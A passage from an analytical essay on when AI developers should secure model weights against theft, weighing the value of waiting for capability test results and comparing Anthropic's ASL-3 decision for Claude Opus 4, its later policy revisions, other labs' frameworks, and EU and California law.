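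Other thieves may prefer to wait. A spy agency that knows of one unpatched flaw in a developer's systems may be able to use it only once, so waiting to find out which model is worth stealing has an option value for the agency too. If many thieves wait, early protection is worth less, and the developer needs most of its security just after the results.

Test results can harm the developer if thieves see them too. In the base example, a developer that learns the truth has an expected later cost of 5.3, compared with 17.2 for one that learns nothing. But if the results leak, thieves may try much harder to steal the models that tested as dangerous. If that raises their chance of beating high security from 2% to more than about 14%, the developer would have been better off if nobody had run the tests. Quasi-option value is then negative, which can't happen in Traeger's model or Epstein's, because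 both assume that the danger doesn't depend on what the decision-maker learns.

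## Do developers and lawmakers set security before capabilities are known?

In May 2025 Anthropic came close to doing what the precautionary claim recommends when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protection than its earlier models, without knowing whether the model needed it. The company has kept that protection since, but in 2026 it stopped promising to go further on its own. Under their own rules, other developers mostly wait for test results before strengthening security. The laws in California and the European Union apply earlier but largely let the developer decide the level of security.

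### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grades its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale separate from RAND's. ASL-2 security is meant to stop opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. Under the policy in force at the time, a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

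Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next leading model, Opus 4, the stronger protection even if the need was still unclear by then. Opus 4 clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it launched the model.

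The upgrade was part of a set of more than 100 new security controls. The two-person rule for access to the weights also required a physical security key and a stated reason, and permission expired automatically. The caps on outgoing data were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to lower them over time.

Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and because it expected to have to revise them. Neither reason is quasi-option value. The first is about lead time, and the second is about learning how well the protections work rather than what the model can do.

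The decision still resembles the 1974 argument, because Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was found to be below the threshold. The decision meets the five premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Does the decision meet it? |
|---|---|
| The loss is permanent | Yes. A thief could run the model on other computers, beyond Anthropic's monitoring |
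| The size of the loss is uncertain | Yes. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model was over the threshold |
| Information is coming | Yes at the time, but the later evidence was ambiguous |
| The information can change what the developer does | Yes on paper, since Anthropic could return to ASL-2 |
| The developer can relax the protection | Mostly. It can lift data caps and access rules, but can't recover the work of building them |

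The timing fits the precautionary argument less well, because that argument is about securing weights before test results are known. Anthropic formally activated the standard when it launched Opus 4, and by then the weights had existed for as long as it took to test them. Some of the controls were probably running earlier, since the company began preparing after it released Sonnet 3.7.

### Did Anthropic ever relax the protection?

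Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced trial. Karnofsky led the rewriting of the company's policy but was giving a personal view. Under the 2025 rules, this lack of evidence was not enough to lower the protections. Anthropic needed a good argument that the risk was low, and it didn't have one.

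In February 2026 the company went further and committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the new policy lowered none of the existing safeguards. Anthropic repeated the commitment in July, and its plans in October still included it.

The option to relax Opus 4's security has probably lost most of its value. Anthropic has since trained more capable models that need at least the same protection, so lowering it for Opus 4 alone would save little. The spending turned out to serve several models. Anthropic also says that ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations, so it had little reason to regret adopting the standard early.

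The company did narrow the standard shortly before the launch by excluding all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the weapons threat the company had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than by stealing the weights. If so, weight theft was a smaller part of the danger that triggered ASL-3 than the name "security standard" suggests. But this reasoning only covers weapons made by people with basic training, and a state that stole a model for hacking would not need large numbers of users.

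Karnofsky also questions how much effort should go into protecting the weights. Anthropic's push for ASL-3 built up its security staff and led to the data caps, which Karnofsky considers a fairly good bet. But the push may have drawn attention away from dull, general improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. A developer that applies the precautionary claim only to weights could also neglect those improvements.

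### Protecting until danger is ruled out

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the burden of proof was on safety. The procedure had three steps.

1. Anthropic checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. The usual sign was an improvement equal to using four times as much effective computing power. Six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model also counted.
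2. If so, testers had about a month to show that the model was unlikely to reach any of the danger thresholds.
3. If they couldn't, the company acted as though the model had crossed the threshold.

The testers had to assume that somebody might steal the weights, so they tested versions without safety training and left some margin for improvements a thief could make in the following months.

The alternative is to start with low security and raise it only if tests show that a model is dangerous. The next table compares this rule with starting with high security and lowering it only if tests rule out danger. It gives the total expected costs over both periods in the base example, where high security costs 15 per period.

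| Chance of danger | Test results | Protect once danger is shown | Protect until danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Clear and correct | 26.0 | 22.4 |
| 10% | Never settle the question | 39.2 | 34.0 |
| 1% | Clear and correct | 5.8 | 17.7 |
| 1% | Never settle the question | 7.2 | 30.5 |

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the second rule costs less than the first, especially when the tests never settle the question. If the chance is only 1%, the second rule costs about three times as much as the first with clear tests and four times as much without them, because the developer pays to guard many ordinary models. So the second rule makes sense only with a way to exempt models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The first step of Anthropic's procedure did this by requiring no further testing for a model that wasn't notably more capable than the last.

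The 2025 policy also covered the case where Anthropic found that a model needed ASL-3 security but couldn't provide it in time. Anthropic could move the weights to an isolated network that met the standard. If no such measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. The precautionary claim depends on quick responses like these.

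### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

In the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected two later thresholds to require ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. A model would cross the first if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined and planned to fill in the details as models approached the thresholds.

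Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced its earlier approach with two lists. The first covers the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused to improve its safeguards and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development.

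Anthropic moved security against states to the industry list, where it remained in version 3.4 in July. It now recommends roughly SL4 for two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate the work of large research teams. For the first kind, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more of the ways people might use the model. For the second, it promises to research better security and closely monitor its own AI development, but it doesn't commit to a particular level of protection for the weights.

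If tests showed that a model had crossed either threshold, the new policy would not generally oblige Anthropic to guard the weights any better. The exceptions apply to a model that can automate research. Anthropic would delay development to meet something like the industry standard if it clearly had the lead, and it would match its rivals if all of them had strong protections. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. But the 2025 policy tied the response to the test results, which gave those results most of their option value. Under the new policy, their value depends much more on what the company's leaders decide at the time.

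Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 study as one of its reasons. RAND called SL5, the top security level, "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. Anthropic took this as an illustration that a company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to achieve, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

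RAND's view is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to drop the promise of security against states, which Anthropic now equates with roughly SL4. RAND's later proposal for SL5 facilities also suggests that SL5 is now possible for some uses.

Karnofsky gives better reasons. He says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the later thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

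The old policy also gave staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a later threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced a very costly pause. Karnofsky didn't think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt this pressure. Williams and Freund see the same incentive. This is a difficulty for the precautionary claim, because the value of waiting for test results depends on both how honestly the developer assesses the models and what the results lead to. A harsh automatic response makes the results matter more but gives the developer a reason to avoid bad ones.

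Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's earlier policy started from strong protection but had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals didn't match them. The new version starts from weaker protection, which Anthropic may strengthen. They came to view the change fairly positively, mainly because Anthropic is more open about its constraints and publishes more about its risks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and finds almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The promise to keep ASL-3 is a meaningful commitment on weight security, but the policy commits to little above that level.

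Anthropic has at least begun to prepare for stronger security. In early 2026 it planned to study how it would work under extreme protection, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in May the company postponed the study's first stage to September to improve its ordinary security first. The company also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

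Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much this would reduce productivity, and had looked at which systems would take longest to change. The prospect of learning favours this kind of early preparation most. But the roadmap's target for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027, and Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the protection could arrive after the capability.

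### Other developers and the law

Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires stronger safeguards before deployment if a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability, and also during development if it reaches "Critical". The safeguards are therefore triggered by test results, and for High models they aren't required until deployment, which may be long after the weights first exist.

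OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious than this. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. In August 2026 it strengthened its weight security while still testing Astra.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommends a security level for each dangerous ability, from roughly SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale. It relies on early-warning tests to detect when a model is close to reaching one of these abilities. Google DeepMind also said in 2025 that whether it followed its recommendations might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made the same distinction between recommending measures and following them a year later.

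Lawmakers have mostly chosen a different trigger. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risks if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those who follow its security chapter must protect such a model throughout its life and state which attackers they intend to stop. They must consider the model's expected abilities as well as its current ones, but can add protections in stages as it improves. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would then gain little.

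California's SB 53 applies to developers that have begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, which might happen long after the theft.

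| Rule | What triggers weight security | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Evaluation, if it fails to rule out danger | ASL-3, with ASL-4 expected later |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Evaluation, with current protections as a minimum | ASL-3 or better |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluation, with deployment as the deadline for High models | OpenAI's own standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Evaluation | About SL2 to SL4, as a recommendation |
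| EU code of practice | Training | Set by the developer, based partly on expected abilities |
| California's SB 53 | Training | Whatever the developer's framework describes |

The two laws come closer to covering the period before evaluation, because a developer knows how much computing power it will use before it knows what the model can do. But computing power is a crude guide to danger, and neither law requires a fixed security level, such as SL3, from the first snapshot. The EU code comes nearest to the precautionary claim because it refers to expected abilities, but a developer that expects a model to be ordinary can still choose modest protection, even if there is a small chance that the model will be very dangerous.

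In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a US federal law that would work similarly. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. They would have to protect the whole development process at a level that matches the consequences of a breach, and report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Reporting would help others prepare, but the law still wouldn't specify how a developer should judge the consequences of a breach before testing the model.

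### Who bears the loss?

Leaving the security level to developers is a bigger problem because they value the option less than society does. If a thief used a stolen model to attack hospitals or make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company.

If the developer in the base example counts only a tenth of the harm, the most it would pay for early security falls from 18.7 to 1.6, far below the price of 15. Its quasi-option value, the value of learning, falls about fortyfold, from 11.88 to 0.30, because this developer would choose low security if it learned nothing and would save only a little by tightening security for a dangerous model. It would pay for early security only if it counted at least about 81% of the harm.

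Competition adds to the problem because a rival may take the lead if strong security slows a developer's research. The developer counts this as a loss, but for society part of it is only a transfer, since the rival gains customers that the developer loses. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

Anthropic would reply that society also loses if the new leader is less careful. That is possible, but it is a much better argument against pausing for years than against security a company can afford while it keeps working. Weak security can also let a rival take the lead by stealing the weights.

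A more direct reply is that developers already have a strong reason to protect their weights, because theft damages their investment. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. Suppose the developer in the example counts a tenth of the harm from a theft, as before, but also loses 50 units of business whether or not the model is dangerous. It would then pay up to 9.0 units for early security instead of 1.6. If the lost business were about 90 units, it would pay the full 15.

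At that point, however, its quasi-option value is zero, because the developer would guard every model heavily whatever the tests showed. Even an ordinary model would be too valuable to lose. Commercial interest can lead a company to buy the same protection that the precautionary claim recommends, but for a different reason, and only if the thief would damage the company's business. If a spy agency copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer might lose few customers, but the agency could still do a great deal of harm to everyone else. Developers are also least prepared to stop this kind of thief.
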